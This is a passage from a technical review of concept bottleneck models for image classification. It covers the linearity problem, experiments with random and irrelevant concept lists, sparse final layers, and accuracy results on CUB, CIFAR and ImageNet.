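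1. Show GPT-4o the name of each class and a few varied training images, and ask for concepts.
2. Score all training images on all concepts with CLIP, and drop concepts that match their class's images poorly.
3. Find the concept whose scores have a nearly identical pattern to those of the most other concepts. Keep it, delete the others in its group, and assign it to every class that any of them belonged to. Repeat this until no concepts are left to process.
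4. Keep at most eight concepts per class that belong to that class alone. The exact limit varies by dataset.
5. Label an image as showing a concept if the concept belongs to the image's class and CLIP's score is above 0.20. Train a concept layer on these labels, followed by a sparse final layer.

The merging step compares two concepts by the cosine similarity of their CLIP scores across images, so it can combine phrases with different wording. The cutoff for merging is between 0.9996 and 0.9999. It has to be this high because CLIP's scores are all positive and similar in size. If one concept scores 0.20 and 0.22 on two images and another scores 0.22 and 0.20, their cosine similarity is still 0.995, even though they rank the images in opposite order. Subtracting each concept's mean first, as label-free CBM does, would separate them far more clearly.

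Sharing in PS-CBM affects only the concept labels. The final layer can still give any class a weight for any concept, so the design discourages classes from using irrelevant concepts but doesn't prevent it. The labels also depend on the image's class, as in VLG-CBM, so a neuron may learn to recognise a class instead of its concept. Merged concepts reduce this risk because they cover several classes.

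With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, PS-CBM was more accurate than eight other bottleneck models on all eleven datasets. On CUB, it reached 70.1%, compared with 68.0% for VLG-CBM and 66.8% for LaBo. PS-CBM also generates its concepts from images, so sharing concepts between classes may not be the main reason for its higher accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues also propose a measure that rewards short lists, concept-efficient accuracy. With m concepts and K classes, it is

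CEA = accuracy / (log_b m)^0.25

where the base b is log₂ K rounded up, the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could give every class a different combination. For the 200 species in CUB, b is 8. PS-CBM's score of 53.3% on CUB implies about 500 concepts, while LaBo's 46.1% corresponds to its usual 10,000. The penalty for long lists is mild. At equal accuracy, a model with 10,000 concepts would score only about 9% lower than one with 500, though nobody could read its list.

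## When the concept layer is linear, what does high accuracy show?

A long concept list is hard to read, and it also makes high accuracy weaker evidence that a model uses its concepts. If the concept layer is linear and the list is long enough, the final layer can recover everything in the embedding from the concept scores, so the names of the concepts don't limit how accurate the model can be.

### How two linear layers become one

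The argument has four steps:

1. The concept layer is linear, so the concept scores are W_c f(x).
2. The final layer is linear too, so the class scores are W_F W_c f(x) + b_F.
3. The product W_F W_c is a single matrix with K rows and d columns, so the whole model is a linear classifier on the embedding, just like a linear probe.
4. Suppose the concept vectors span the embedding space, meaning that every list of d numbers is some weighted sum of them. Then for any K × d matrix, including the one a linear probe learns, there is a W_F that makes W_F W_c equal to it.

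Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues call this the linearity problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) and find it in post-hoc CBM, label-free CBM and VLG-CBM. Standardising the scores, as label-free CBM does, does not remove the problem, because W_F and b_F can absorb the subtraction and the division.

For example, suppose the embedding has two numbers and a linear probe separates woodpeckers from crows with the weights (2, −1), where a positive result means "woodpecker". An image with the embedding (3, 4) gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. Two bottleneck models can produce the same result:

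| Concepts | Concept vectors | Concept scores | Final-layer weights | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red head", "long beak" | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 7, −1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 2 |
| "magistrate", "civil" | (1, 2), (3, 1) | 11, 13 | −1, 1 | 2 |

Both models make the same prediction as the probe on every image, because 0.5 × (1, 1) + 1.5 × (1, −1) and −1 × (1, 2) + 1 × (3, 1) both equal the probe's weight vector, (2, −1). The model that uses legal terms is therefore as accurate as the one that uses bird features.

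This fails when there are too few concepts. With "red head" alone, images with the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a concept score of 7, so the final layer can't tell them apart, although the probe gives them scores of 2 and 5. Accuracy then depends on whether that one direction is useful for the task.

Step 4 also works only if the final layer's weights can take any value. A sparse final layer must keep many weights at zero, so sparsity is the main remaining constraint in many of these designs.

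### How many concepts it takes

Srivastava and colleagues proved a limit on how much accuracy in matching a probe can suffer when the concepts mean nothing at all. They fill W_c with random numbers from a standard normal distribution and take a linear classifier with weights w on the embedding. If the best final layer on k random concepts tries to match this classifier's output, the expected squared error E(k) satisfies

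E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d

E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which is the variance of the embeddings in the direction where they vary most. The result covers a single output. With many classes, it applies to each class score separately.

The k random vectors span a random k-dimensional subspace, which on average contains a fraction k/d of the squared length of w. The final layer can reproduce the part of w in this subspace exactly. The rest of w has expected squared length (1 − k/d) ‖w‖², and the squared error is at most λ_max times that. With d = 1,024, the bound falls to three quarters of its initial value at 256 concepts, to half at 512, and to zero at 1,024.

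The real error can fall faster than this. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that embeddings may vary in far fewer than d directions, in which case fewer random concepts are enough.

This fits the CUB experiment in which Yan and colleagues found that 512 random phrases did almost as well as 512 attributes from GPT-3. The CLIP embeddings they used also have 512 dimensions. Accuracy changed little with 256 random phrases but dropped sharply with 64.

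They suspect that the text embeddings of random phrases are nearly at right angles to each other, so that 512 of them preserve all the information in the image embedding. In principle, any 512 linearly independent vectors would do this. But if the vectors are almost parallel, the final layer needs very large weights to separate them, which are hard to learn.

Yan and colleagues also tested phrases that combined one to three random colours with the word "wings", as in "red wings". These phrases resemble one another, so a long list of them preserves less of the embedding than a long list of random words. This may be why they did worse than random words in long lists. They did better in short lists, because each phrase describes something about birds.

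The published models differ widely in how their number of concepts compares with the size of the embedding:

| Model | Dataset | Concepts (M) | Embedding size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | ImageNet | 50,000 | 768 |
| Label-free CBM | ImageNet | 4,505 | 2,048 |
| Post-hoc CBM, text vectors | CIFAR-100 | 527 | 1,024 |
| Post-hoc CBM, image vectors | CIFAR-100 | 170 | 1,024 |
| Label-free CBM | CIFAR-10 | 128 | 1,024 |
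| Learning to search (LM4CV) | CUB | 32 | 512 |

Both ImageNet models have more than twice as many concepts (M) as dimensions (d), so their accuracy alone is weak evidence about the concepts. However, the concept vectors may not span the space even when M exceeds d. CLIP computes its scores from embeddings of limited length, so a layer that copies 4,505 columns of scores may have far fewer than 4,505 linearly independent rows.

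Accuracy is more informative for the shorter lists. On CIFAR-10, label-free CBM reached 86.4% with 128 concepts, 2.4 points below a linear probe on the same backbone. On average, 128 random directions would capture an eighth of the probe's squared weights, so the trained concept vectors probably point in directions that help distinguish the classes. This doesn't show that each vector measures the concept it is named after.

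A loss of accuracy is just as hard to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga takes the gap between label-free models and black-box networks as a sign that the concept lists lack information. That is plausible for short lists, but with long ones the concept scores may contain everything the probe uses, and the gap may instead come from the restrictions on the final layer.

### Random strings, Roman law and shuffled scores

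Tapli and colleagues tested the linearity problem on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, as part of a framework called CBM-Suite. They used a ResNet-50 backbone with 2,048-dimensional embeddings and trained a concept layer to predict the scores of SAIL, a pair of image and text encoders that serves the same purpose as CLIP.

They compared GPT-3's phrases from label-free CBM with two irrelevant lists, one of 2,500 random strings of letters (such as "hboxpfschan") and one of words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law (such as "mancipatio"). The linear models exceeded 85% accuracy with either list, compared with 91.3% for a linear probe.

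In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) shuffled CLIP's scores across the training images, so that a picture of a whale might get the scores of a tractor, and trained a label-free CBM on them. This kept the concept names but removed their connection to the images. The model reached 65.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 64.8% for a model trained on the correct scores.

This experiment required turning off label-free CBM's final filter, which would have deleted every concept. A developer who follows the full published procedure would therefore notice the problem, though not from the accuracy.

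### Whether the trained scores mean anything

These results concern what the final layer can do with a set of scores, and they don't show that a properly trained model's scores are meaningless. A teacher may total a student's points on the algebra and geometry parts of an exam, then compute the grade as a weighted sum of the totals. The grade is a linear function of the points on individual questions, so the teacher could calculate it without the totals, but the totals still measure how well the student did in algebra and geometry.

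Similarly, each concept score depends only on its own row of W_c. If the row for "red head" responds to red heads, multiplying W_c by W_F doesn't change that. Two concept sets may lead to the same predicted classes even if only one gives scores that usefully describe the image. Tapli and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the collapse makes the model's behaviour independent of the concept set.

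Checking whether the scores measure their concepts therefore requires a separate test. Debole and colleagues suggest training one linear classifier on the true concept labels, when these are available, and another on the model's concept scores. If the classifier trained on the scores is more accurate, the scores contain information about the class that the concepts don't provide.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained several classifiers on CUB's original concept labels, which describe each photograph separately. The best one identified species with only 37.5% accuracy, whereas the reported accuracy of many concept bottleneck models is over 70%.

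The gap doesn't prove that these models misuse their concepts, because the labels are noisy and yes-or-no labels omit detail that a graded score can legitimately record, such as how curved a beak is. To find out where the extra accuracy came from, Saralajew and colleagues restricted a ResNet-50 to small patches of the image. The accuracy a classifier could achieve from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, which suggests that most of the extra class information came from features spread over areas larger than a single beak or wing patch. They tested models trained on human labels, so the figures don't carry over directly to models built on CLIP.

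Another test is whether correcting the concepts improves accuracy. Park replaced a label-free CBM's concept scores on CIFAR-10 with the average score of training images that had the same concept label. After 50 corrections per image, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8%. In a model that passes on only yes-or-no concepts, the same number of corrections raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3%.

The label-free model's final layer therefore seems to depend on small variations in the scores, and not only on whether a concept is present. The test somewhat disadvantages this model, because its final layer was trained on graded scores and not on such combinations of averages. But a person who corrects a concept wants the prediction to improve, and here it got worse.

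### How far a nonlinearity helps

Tapli and colleagues propose to prevent the collapse by placing a ReLU between two linear layers in the concept encoder, which turns the embedding into concept scores. With this change, accuracy on ImageNet100 was about 25 percentage points lower with random strings than with GPT-3's phrases, and the results varied more between training runs.

This makes accuracy more sensitive to the concept list, though less than the drop might suggest. The model reached about 85.5% with GPT-3's phrases, so it must still have classified roughly 60% of the images correctly with random strings, compared with 1% for guessing. There were also fewer random strings (2,500) than phrases (4,751), which could account for part of the drop.

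The formula shows why a ReLU in this position is no guarantee. Leaving out constants, the encoder computes hidden features h(x) = ReLU(W_1 f(x)) and then the concept scores W_2 h(x). The class scores are

W_F W_2 h(x)

and W_F W_2 is again a single matrix. If the rows of W_2 span the space of hidden features, the final layer can reproduce any linear classifier on h(x), whatever the concepts are called. The concept list affects what such a classifier can achieve only through the information that training leaves in h(x).

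A ReLU doesn't have to discard information either. If one hidden unit computes ReLU(u) and another computes ReLU(−u), their difference is always u. For u = −2, that is 0 − 2 = −2. With 2d hidden units, one such pair for each of the embedding's d dimensions, the encoder could pass on the entire embedding. The 25-point drop shows that training on random strings didn't produce hidden features this informative, but a wider encoder or a different loss could change that result.

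Schmalwasser and colleagues make a similar point about tanh, a reversible function that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. A final classifier that can undo tanh could recover the embedding from enough random concepts. A linear final layer can't undo it exactly, but a small neural network could learn to do so approximately.

Replacing each score with a yes or no discards much more information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way of limiting what passes through the concepts. In Park's test with shuffled concept labels, a model with yes-or-no concepts fell to 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the same as random guessing.

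Even this isn't enough if the training labels reveal the class, as CUB's species-level labels do. Saralajew and colleagues note that a model can recognise the species first and then output that species' labels, as if from a lookup table. Its concept scores would look perfect when measured against those labels, even though they didn't depend on whether a beak or a wing was visible.

### Recovering accuracy with a teacher

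The ReLU lowers accuracy even with relevant concepts. To compensate, Tapli and colleagues use distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, called the teacher. Their teacher is a linear probe on the same embedding. Once the concept encoder is in place, the final layer learns from both the correct labels and the teacher's class probabilities.

The teacher's probabilities contain more detail than the labels. For a picture of a woodpecker, the label gives only the correct class, while the teacher might assign 70% to "woodpecker", 25% to a similar bird and almost nothing to "truck". Before comparing the two models' probabilities, Tapli and colleagues divide the class scores by a temperature (2 for ImageNet100). This makes the smaller probabilities larger, so the final layer learns more from them.

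| Concept encoder | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| With ReLU | 82.27% | 85.56% |

Without distillation, the ReLU lowers accuracy by 5.7 points, and distillation recovers a little over half of that. Accuracy with distillation is still almost six points below the probe's 91.3%. On Places365, distillation raised accuracy only from 33.6% to 35.4%, while the probe reached 47.3%.

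Tapli and colleagues leave open whether distilled models use their concepts properly or pick up class information that the concepts don't describe. The second possibility is a concern because the teacher doesn't use the concepts. In the collapse argument, the final layer reproduces a linear probe from arbitrary scores, and distillation pushes the final layer in that direction.

On the other hand, distillation affects only the final layer, so it doesn't change the concept scores. The model that lost 25 points with random strings had also been distilled, so distillation didn't make up for a bad concept list. Correcting individual concepts before and after distillation would address the question more directly.

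CBM-Suite also includes a way to rate a concept list without training a model. For each image, it takes the 100 highest concept scores from an image-text model, converts them to probabilities with a softmax, and computes their entropy. Low entropy means a few concepts stand out. With SAIL on ImageNet100, GPT-3's phrases had an entropy of 3.66, compared with 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings.

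With CLIP, the measure barely separates relevant words from irrelevant ones. On ImageNet100, the entropy was 4.479 for GPT-3's phrases and 4.480 for Roman law terms. On CUB, the Roman law terms scored better than the human-written bird attributes (4.42 against 4.46, where lower is better). Tapli and colleagues recommend judging a list separately for each image-text model, but the measure is little help in doing so for CLIP.

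### CHOQOLATE, a nonlinear classifier that people can read

A nonlinear final classifier is usually harder to interpret than a list of weights. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) presents one whose nonlinear parts have a simple meaning. The classifier rescales each CLIP concept score to lie between 0 and 1, combines the scores into a few intermediate values called nodes, and then combines the nodes into class scores.

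Both steps use a Choquet integral, a formula from decision theory for combining criteria that interact. For scores u_1, u_2 and so on, it adds up

- a_j u_j for each concept j;
- b_jl min(u_j, u_l) for each pair of concepts j and l;
- c_jl max(u_j, u_l) for each pair.

The weights a, b and c are zero or more and sum to 1. The minimum of the two concept scores is high only if both scores are high, so it works like "and", while the maximum is high if either score is high, so it works like "or".

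Suppose a node uses only "hair" with a score of 0.8 and "muzzle" with 0.6. Their individual weights are 0.3 and 0.1, the weight of the minimum is 0.4, and the weight of the maximum is 0.2. The node's value is then

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.70

Each concept's Shapley value, its share of the credit, is its own weight plus half the total weight of the pairs that include it. This gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 for "hair" and 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 for "muzzle". A reader can summarise a node by these shares without going through the pairs. In a model that distinguishes cats, dogs and cars, one node grouped "ear", "muzzle" and "torso", and another grouped "bodywork", "license plate" and "engine".

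Kazmierczak and colleagues compared CHOQOLATE with other methods limited to eight intermediate values. It classified types of place in everyday photographs with 64.2% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for post-hoc CBM. On cats, dogs and cars, it was slightly less accurate, at 95.1% against 96.7%. On the 200 species in CUB, it reached 34.2% in the main comparison but 54.6% in another experiment that appears to use the same task and settings. Both figures are far below a linear probe's accuracy.

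The low CUB accuracy comes largely from having only eight nodes. A purely linear model with eight intermediate values couldn't reproduce most linear probes for 200 classes either, so the narrow middle layer is enough to prevent the collapse described above. The minimum and maximum terms seem to matter less. When Kazmierczak and colleagues added them to a version with only the individual weights, accuracy on the place photographs and the quality of the nodes hardly changed. The terms helped only together with a penalty that kept most of the pair weights small.

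Experiments with misleading concepts give some evidence that CHOQOLATE uses its concepts in the intended sense. In the Waterbirds dataset, most training pictures show water birds in front of water and land birds in front of land. After training, Kazmierczak and colleagues set the weights for the background concepts to zero. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 46.5% to 68.3%, with a standard deviation of about ten points between runs. If the background concepts had carried arbitrary information, removing them would probably not have raised this accuracy.

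CHOQOLATE uses CLIP's concept scores without correcting them. It groups related concepts on the assumption that their scores are similar, so a high value for the node with "ear" and "muzzle" doesn't show which of the two is visible. As in LaBo, no weight is negative, so the absence of a concept can't be part of an explanation. The number of weights per node is the square of the number of concepts, which is about 51,000 for the 226 concepts used on CUB and would be over 20 million for label-free CBM's 4,505 ImageNet concepts.

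## Sparse final layers and what they cost

Label-free CBM's final layer for ImageNet has 4.5 million weights, one for each pair of a concept and a class. Training sets all but 34,550 of them to zero, which leaves about 35 concepts per class. A person can read a list of that length. Sparsity also makes it harder for the final layer to rebuild a linear probe from meaningless concept scores, but the model usually loses some accuracy.

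### The elastic net

Oikarinen and colleagues train the final layer with the elastic net, a method from statistics that adds two penalties on the weights to the usual classification error. Training looks for the W_F and b_F that minimise

(1/N) Σ_i L(W_F s(x_i) + b_F, y_i) + λ [α Σ |w| + ((1 − α)/2) Σ w²]

Here y_i is the correct class of training image i, L is the cross-entropy loss, and the last two sums run over all weights w in W_F. λ sets the overall strength of the penalties, and α sets the balance between them. Label-free CBM uses α = 0.99, so the penalty on absolute values dominates.

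The absolute-value penalty produces the zeros. After each training step, the solver moves every weight a fixed distance towards zero, and any weight that would cross zero is set to zero. If the distance is 0.02, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.48 and a weight of 0.01 becomes 0. A weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the classification error enough to offset this repeated shrinkage.

The squared penalty shrinks all weights by the same proportion, so it never makes one exactly zero. It is mainly useful when concepts nearly duplicate each other. If "yellow belly" and "yellow breast" always have the same score, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same predictions. Their absolute values both add up to 1, so the choice between them would be arbitrary without the squared penalty. Their squares add up to 1 and 0.5, so the squared penalty favours sharing the weight between the two concepts.

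Both penalties depend on the scale of the concept scores. If one concept's scores were ten times larger than another's, it could have the same effect with a tenth of the weight, so its penalty would be smaller. This is one reason label-free CBM standardises its scores before fitting the final layer.

### Finding the right strength with GLM-SAGA

Nobody knows in advance which λ will leave 30 concepts per class. GLM-SAGA, a solver that Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, developed for the last layers of ordinary networks, therefore fits a whole series of models:

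1. Compute λ_max, the strength at which every weight is zero and the model has only its constants.
2. Choose 100 values of λ from λ_max down to a thousandth of it, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
3. Fit the model for each value in turn, starting from the weights of the previous model.
4. Choose one model from the series by its sparsity or by its accuracy on held-out images.

The series of models fitted as the regularization strength λ decreases is called the regularization path. As λ falls, more weights become nonzero, and the concepts that enter first tend to be the most useful. Starting each fit from the previous model's weights saves time because neighbouring models are similar.

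Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest model whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. Oikarinen and colleagues instead chose λ so that each model had 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

The second half of the solver's name refers to SAGA, an existing algorithm that stores information about each image's last gradient and uses it to correct for the noise from training on small batches. Storing a full gradient for every ImageNet image would take far too much memory, but in a linear model, one number per class per image is enough to reconstruct it.

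GLM-SAGA made the method practical for large datasets. On 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 2,048 features each, it took 33 minutes on a GPU, while glmnet, the standard solver, took almost 13 hours on a CPU. GLM-SAGA computed the full regularization path for ImageNet in about six hours. With 2,000 images or fewer, glmnet was faster.

### Dense against sparse accuracy

Oikarinen and colleagues also trained label-free CBMs without the sparsity penalty, and fitted sparse layers directly to the backbone's embedding. The sparse label-free CBMs and the sparse layers fitted to the embedding both have 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

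| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, dense | 88.8% | 70.1% | 76.7% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
| Ordinary, sparse | 83.0% | 58.3% | 76.0% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| Label-free CBM, dense | 87.5% | 67.9% | 74.3% | 48.3% | 74.1% |
| Label-free CBM, sparse | 86.4% | 65.1% | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |

Making the final layer sparse lowers label-free CBM's accuracy by 4.6 points on Places365 and by between one and three points on CIFAR and ImageNet. It does not lower accuracy on CUB, where Oikarinen and colleagues say the dense model starts to overfit. On Places365, the dense concept model is almost as accurate as the ordinary network, so sparsity accounts for nearly all of the gap between the sparse model and that network. On ImageNet, the concept layer and the sparsity each account for about two points of the gap.

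Ordinary networks lose much more accuracy on three of the datasets when their final layer is made sparse, including 11.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 10.1 on Places365. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude from the results for sparse models that the concept layer doesn't reduce accuracy. That is roughly true when both models have to be sparse, but a user willing to accept a black box can get higher accuracy from the dense ordinary network.

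The difference probably comes from what each backbone was trained on. The backbones for CUB and ImageNet were trained on those same classes. Such a network ends in a linear layer for these classes, so training makes its individual embedding numbers useful for telling them apart, and a few dozen are enough for each class. The CIFAR backbone was CLIP, and the Places365 backbone was trained on ImageNet. Their embeddings contain the necessary information, but it is spread over many numbers. A concept layer combines those numbers into concepts such as "a bathtub" or "rows of pews", which a language model suggested for these classes, so each class needs fewer concepts than embedding numbers.

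A later comparison by Du and colleagues fits this explanation. They used CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder on ImageNet, with just under 30 nonzero weights per class. A sparse layer on the embedding reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 73.0%, while label-free CBM reduced it only to 79.7%. The sparse layer on the embedding had lost less than two points when the backbone was trained on ImageNet.

Sparsity can even help slightly. *CI-CBM* (2026) presents a concept bottleneck model that learns new classes in stages, training its final layer on artificial concept scores for the old ones. A sparse layer did slightly better than a dense one on both datasets tested, perhaps because the dense one fitted peculiarities of the artificial scores.

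### Counting the concepts

Comparing the accuracy of two bottleneck models is misleading if one uses five concepts per class and the other uses thousands. Srivastava and colleagues therefore introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the number of nonzero weights in W_F divided by the number of classes. The following final layer has three classes and four concepts:

| | Red head | Yellow belly | Pointed beak | Black wings | Nonzero weights |
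|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker | 1.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Goldfinch | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Crow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |

The NEC is (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2. Because it is an average, individual classes can have more concepts or fewer.

ANEC-5 is the model's accuracy when the NEC is 5. To measure it, Srivastava and colleagues take the model on the regularization path whose NEC is closest to 5, then remove its smallest weights until the NEC is exactly 5. In the example, removing the 0.4 would lower the NEC from 2 to 1.67. They also report ANEC-avg, the mean accuracy across NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

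The stricter limit considerably changes label-free CBM's results. The last row below is from Srivastava and colleagues, who used the same backbones as Oikarinen and colleagues.

| Concepts per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.5% | 67.9% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| 25 to 35 | 86.4% | 65.1% | 74.3% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 84.1% | 56.5% | 53.5% | 60.3% |

On CUB, cutting the concepts per class from 211 to about 30 doesn't lower accuracy, but cutting them from 30 to 5 lowers it by over 20 points. Claims that sparsity barely reduces label-free CBM's accuracy therefore apply to lists of about 30 concepts, which few people would read for every decision.

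### Five designs at five concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues compared several designs on the same backbone, CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder. The random model has a concept layer of random numbers and a trained sparse final layer. All figures are ANEC-5.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.6% | 29.5% | 25.4% | 18.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 84.1% | 56.5% | 31.4% | 52.9% |
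| LM4CV | 53.7% | 14.6% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| LaBo | 78.7% | 44.8% | 42.0% | 24.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 65.7% | 60.4% | 59.7% |

VLG-CBM, which learns from an object detector's labels, is the most accurate on every dataset. Its advantage is smaller when the models are allowed to use more concepts. On ImageNet, its ANEC-avg is 62.7%, compared with 62.2% for label-free CBM.

The low figures for LM4CV and LaBo are weak evidence about how well the published models work, because neither was built for this limit. LM4CV learns one short list of concepts for all classes, and its final layer is dense, meaning that every class uses every concept. It can therefore reach an NEC of 5 only if the whole model has five concepts. On ImageNet, it then has to separate 1,000 classes using five concept scores. The random model can choose a different set of five directions for each class from a pool of 4,096, so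 its higher accuracy doesn't mean that random directions are better than LM4CV's concepts.

Even allowing for this, 3.6% on CUB is surprisingly low. Yan and colleagues reported 31.7% for LM4CV with eight concepts, although they used a different CLIP encoder.

LaBo's softmax makes every weight positive, so its final layer can't be sparse. Srivastava and colleagues replaced that layer with a sparse one trained on LaBo's concept scores. The LaBo row therefore tests LaBo's concept list and CLIP's raw scores, but not the weights LaBo initializes from the language model's suggestions.

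VLG-CBM's lead should also be interpreted cautiously, because its class-dependent labels let it do well even with random words as concepts. Once a neuron has effectively learned to detect one species, other concepts add little. This would explain why VLG-CBM's accuracy hardly depends on the limit, with an ANEC-5 of 75.79% and an ANEC-avg of 75.82% on CUB with a ResNet-18 backbone.

### Random concepts that beat trained ones

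Srivastava and colleagues argue that a low NEC limits how much unintended information the final layer can use, because random concepts do much worse at an NEC of 5. This holds for the CLIP backbone but not for the ResNet-18 trained on CUB. With the ResNet-18, the random layer has an ANEC-5 of 68.9%, well above label-free CBM's 53.5% and only about eight points below the black-box network.

The backbone probably explains this too. A network trained on 200 bird species places images of the same species close together and far from those of other species. A random direction therefore gives nearly the same score to all images of a species, and the final layer can use the five most distinctive of 512 such directions. CLIP was not trained to separate these species, and on its embeddings the random layer reaches only 25.4%.

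Label-free CBM has only 211 concepts to choose from, and their scores overlap because many birds have similar features. A real concept such as "a black head" should score high for many species, so five such concepts may not be enough to identify a species. Accuracy could therefore be lower partly because the concepts behave as their names suggest.

An ANEC-5 figure is hard to interpret without the random result for the same backbone. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 trained on its classes, the random layer reaches 41.5%, compared with 60.3% for label-free CBM and 73.2% for VLG-CBM, so the trained concepts clearly improve accuracy in this case.

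### Sparsity-controlled results from 2025 and 2026

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* criticises NEC for limiting the vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. But images of the same class can look very different (a pineapple in a field and a peeled one, for example), so a class may need many concepts even if each image needs only a few.

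De Santis and colleagues propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which counts how many concepts contribute to a decision instead of counting weights. For each image and class, they multiply each concept's score by its weight, ignore the signs, and count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total. The NCC is the average of these counts.

In the small matrix above, suppose an image scores 2.0 for "red head", 0.1 for "pointed beak" and 1.0 for "black wings". The contributions to "woodpecker" are 3.0, 0.04 and 0.8, or 3.84 in total. The first and third add up to 3.8, which is 99% of the total, so the count is 2 even though the class has three nonzero weights. If the threshold were 100% instead of 95%, the count would equal the NEC.

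They used this measure to compare their design, M-CBM, with earlier ones. M-CBM trains a sparse autoencoder on the backbone's embeddings to find directions the network already uses. GPT-4.1 names each direction from example images, then labels about 1,000 images for each concept. A new concept layer learns from these labels. The table gives accuracy at an NCC of 5.

| Model | CUB | ISIC 2018 (skin lesions) | ImageNet |
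|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept checked on every image | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

DN-CBM's concepts are the directions of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP. The VLG-CBM row has no ImageNet figure because checking every concept on every image would have taken about 300 days on one graphics card.

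M-CBM loses only three to seven points at this limit. Its accuracy is slightly lower at an NEC of 5 (72.5% on CUB and 71.2% on ImageNet). However, accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the labels. When InternVL3.5, an open model, replaced GPT-4.1, ImageNet accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell to 56.8%, below label-free CBM.

De Santis and colleagues also trained M-CBM on CUB with random words as the concepts. Real concepts gave higher accuracy when the NCC was between 3 and 5, but random words did about as well from about 10 upwards. If this holds for other designs, accuracy at the common setting of 25 to 35 concepts per class can't show whether the concepts mean anything.

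Another way to reduce the cost of sparsity is to change the concept scores. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, use an image-text model whose embeddings lie in a curved space. Each concept has a cone, wide for general concepts such as "animal" and narrow for specific ones, and an image should lie inside the cones of the concepts that describe it. If φ is the image's angle from the middle of the cone and ω is the angle from the middle to the edge, the concept score is

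max(0, η − φ/ω)

where η sets how strict the test is. With η = 1.5 and ω = 40°, an image at 48° scores 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, while an image at 80° scores 0. Most concepts therefore have a score of exactly zero for any given image.

The next table compares these scores with plain cosine similarities on ImageNet, using the same backbone and the same 2,950 concepts.

| Concepts per class | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Best |
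|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone scores | 17.9% | 34.6% | 44.2% | 52.3% | 56.8% | 58.1% |
| Cosine scores | 10.2% | 15.5% | 26.0% | 40.6% | 46.2% | 57.9% |

Cone scores and cosine scores reach almost the same best accuracy, so they contain about the same information for a final layer with no strict limit on the number of concepts. With ten concepts, cone scores give more than twice the accuracy of cosine scores, probably because cosine scores for different phrases overlap heavily and the final layer needs many of them to cancel out what they share.

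The cosine model that Uyterlinde and colleagues call label-free CBM has no trained concept layer, so its figures are not comparable with those of Srivastava and colleagues. With OpenAI's original CLIP, such cosine scores gave at most 73.8% accuracy on ImageNet, and only 17.4% with five concepts per class. In the earlier comparison, LaBo's raw CLIP scores had a similar problem, while label-free CBM's trained layer reached 52.9%.

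Du and colleagues replace the elastic net with sparsemax, which subtracts one threshold from every number in a list and sets negative results to zero. The threshold is chosen so that the remaining numbers add up to a fixed total, τ. With τ = 1, the numbers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. They write that a higher τ leaves fewer concepts, but in their published algorithm a higher τ leaves more. Lowering τ to 0.3 in the example above leaves only the first number above zero.

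With a ResNet-50 backbone and just under 30 concepts per class, the sparsemax model was about as accurate as label-free CBM on ImageNet (66.3% against 66.0%) and more accurate on CUB (63.5% against 56.9%). Its main benefit is that it can take on new concepts, so these results mostly show that sparsemax is a workable substitute.

### Whether a short list explains the decision

A developer could train a dense model instead of a sparse one and show users only the most important concepts. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB by setting all but the five largest weights for each class to zero and counting how many predictions changed.

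| Model | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| VLG-CBM (trained to an NEC of 5) | 0.12% |
| Label-free CBM | 49.21% |
| LaBo | 81.40% |
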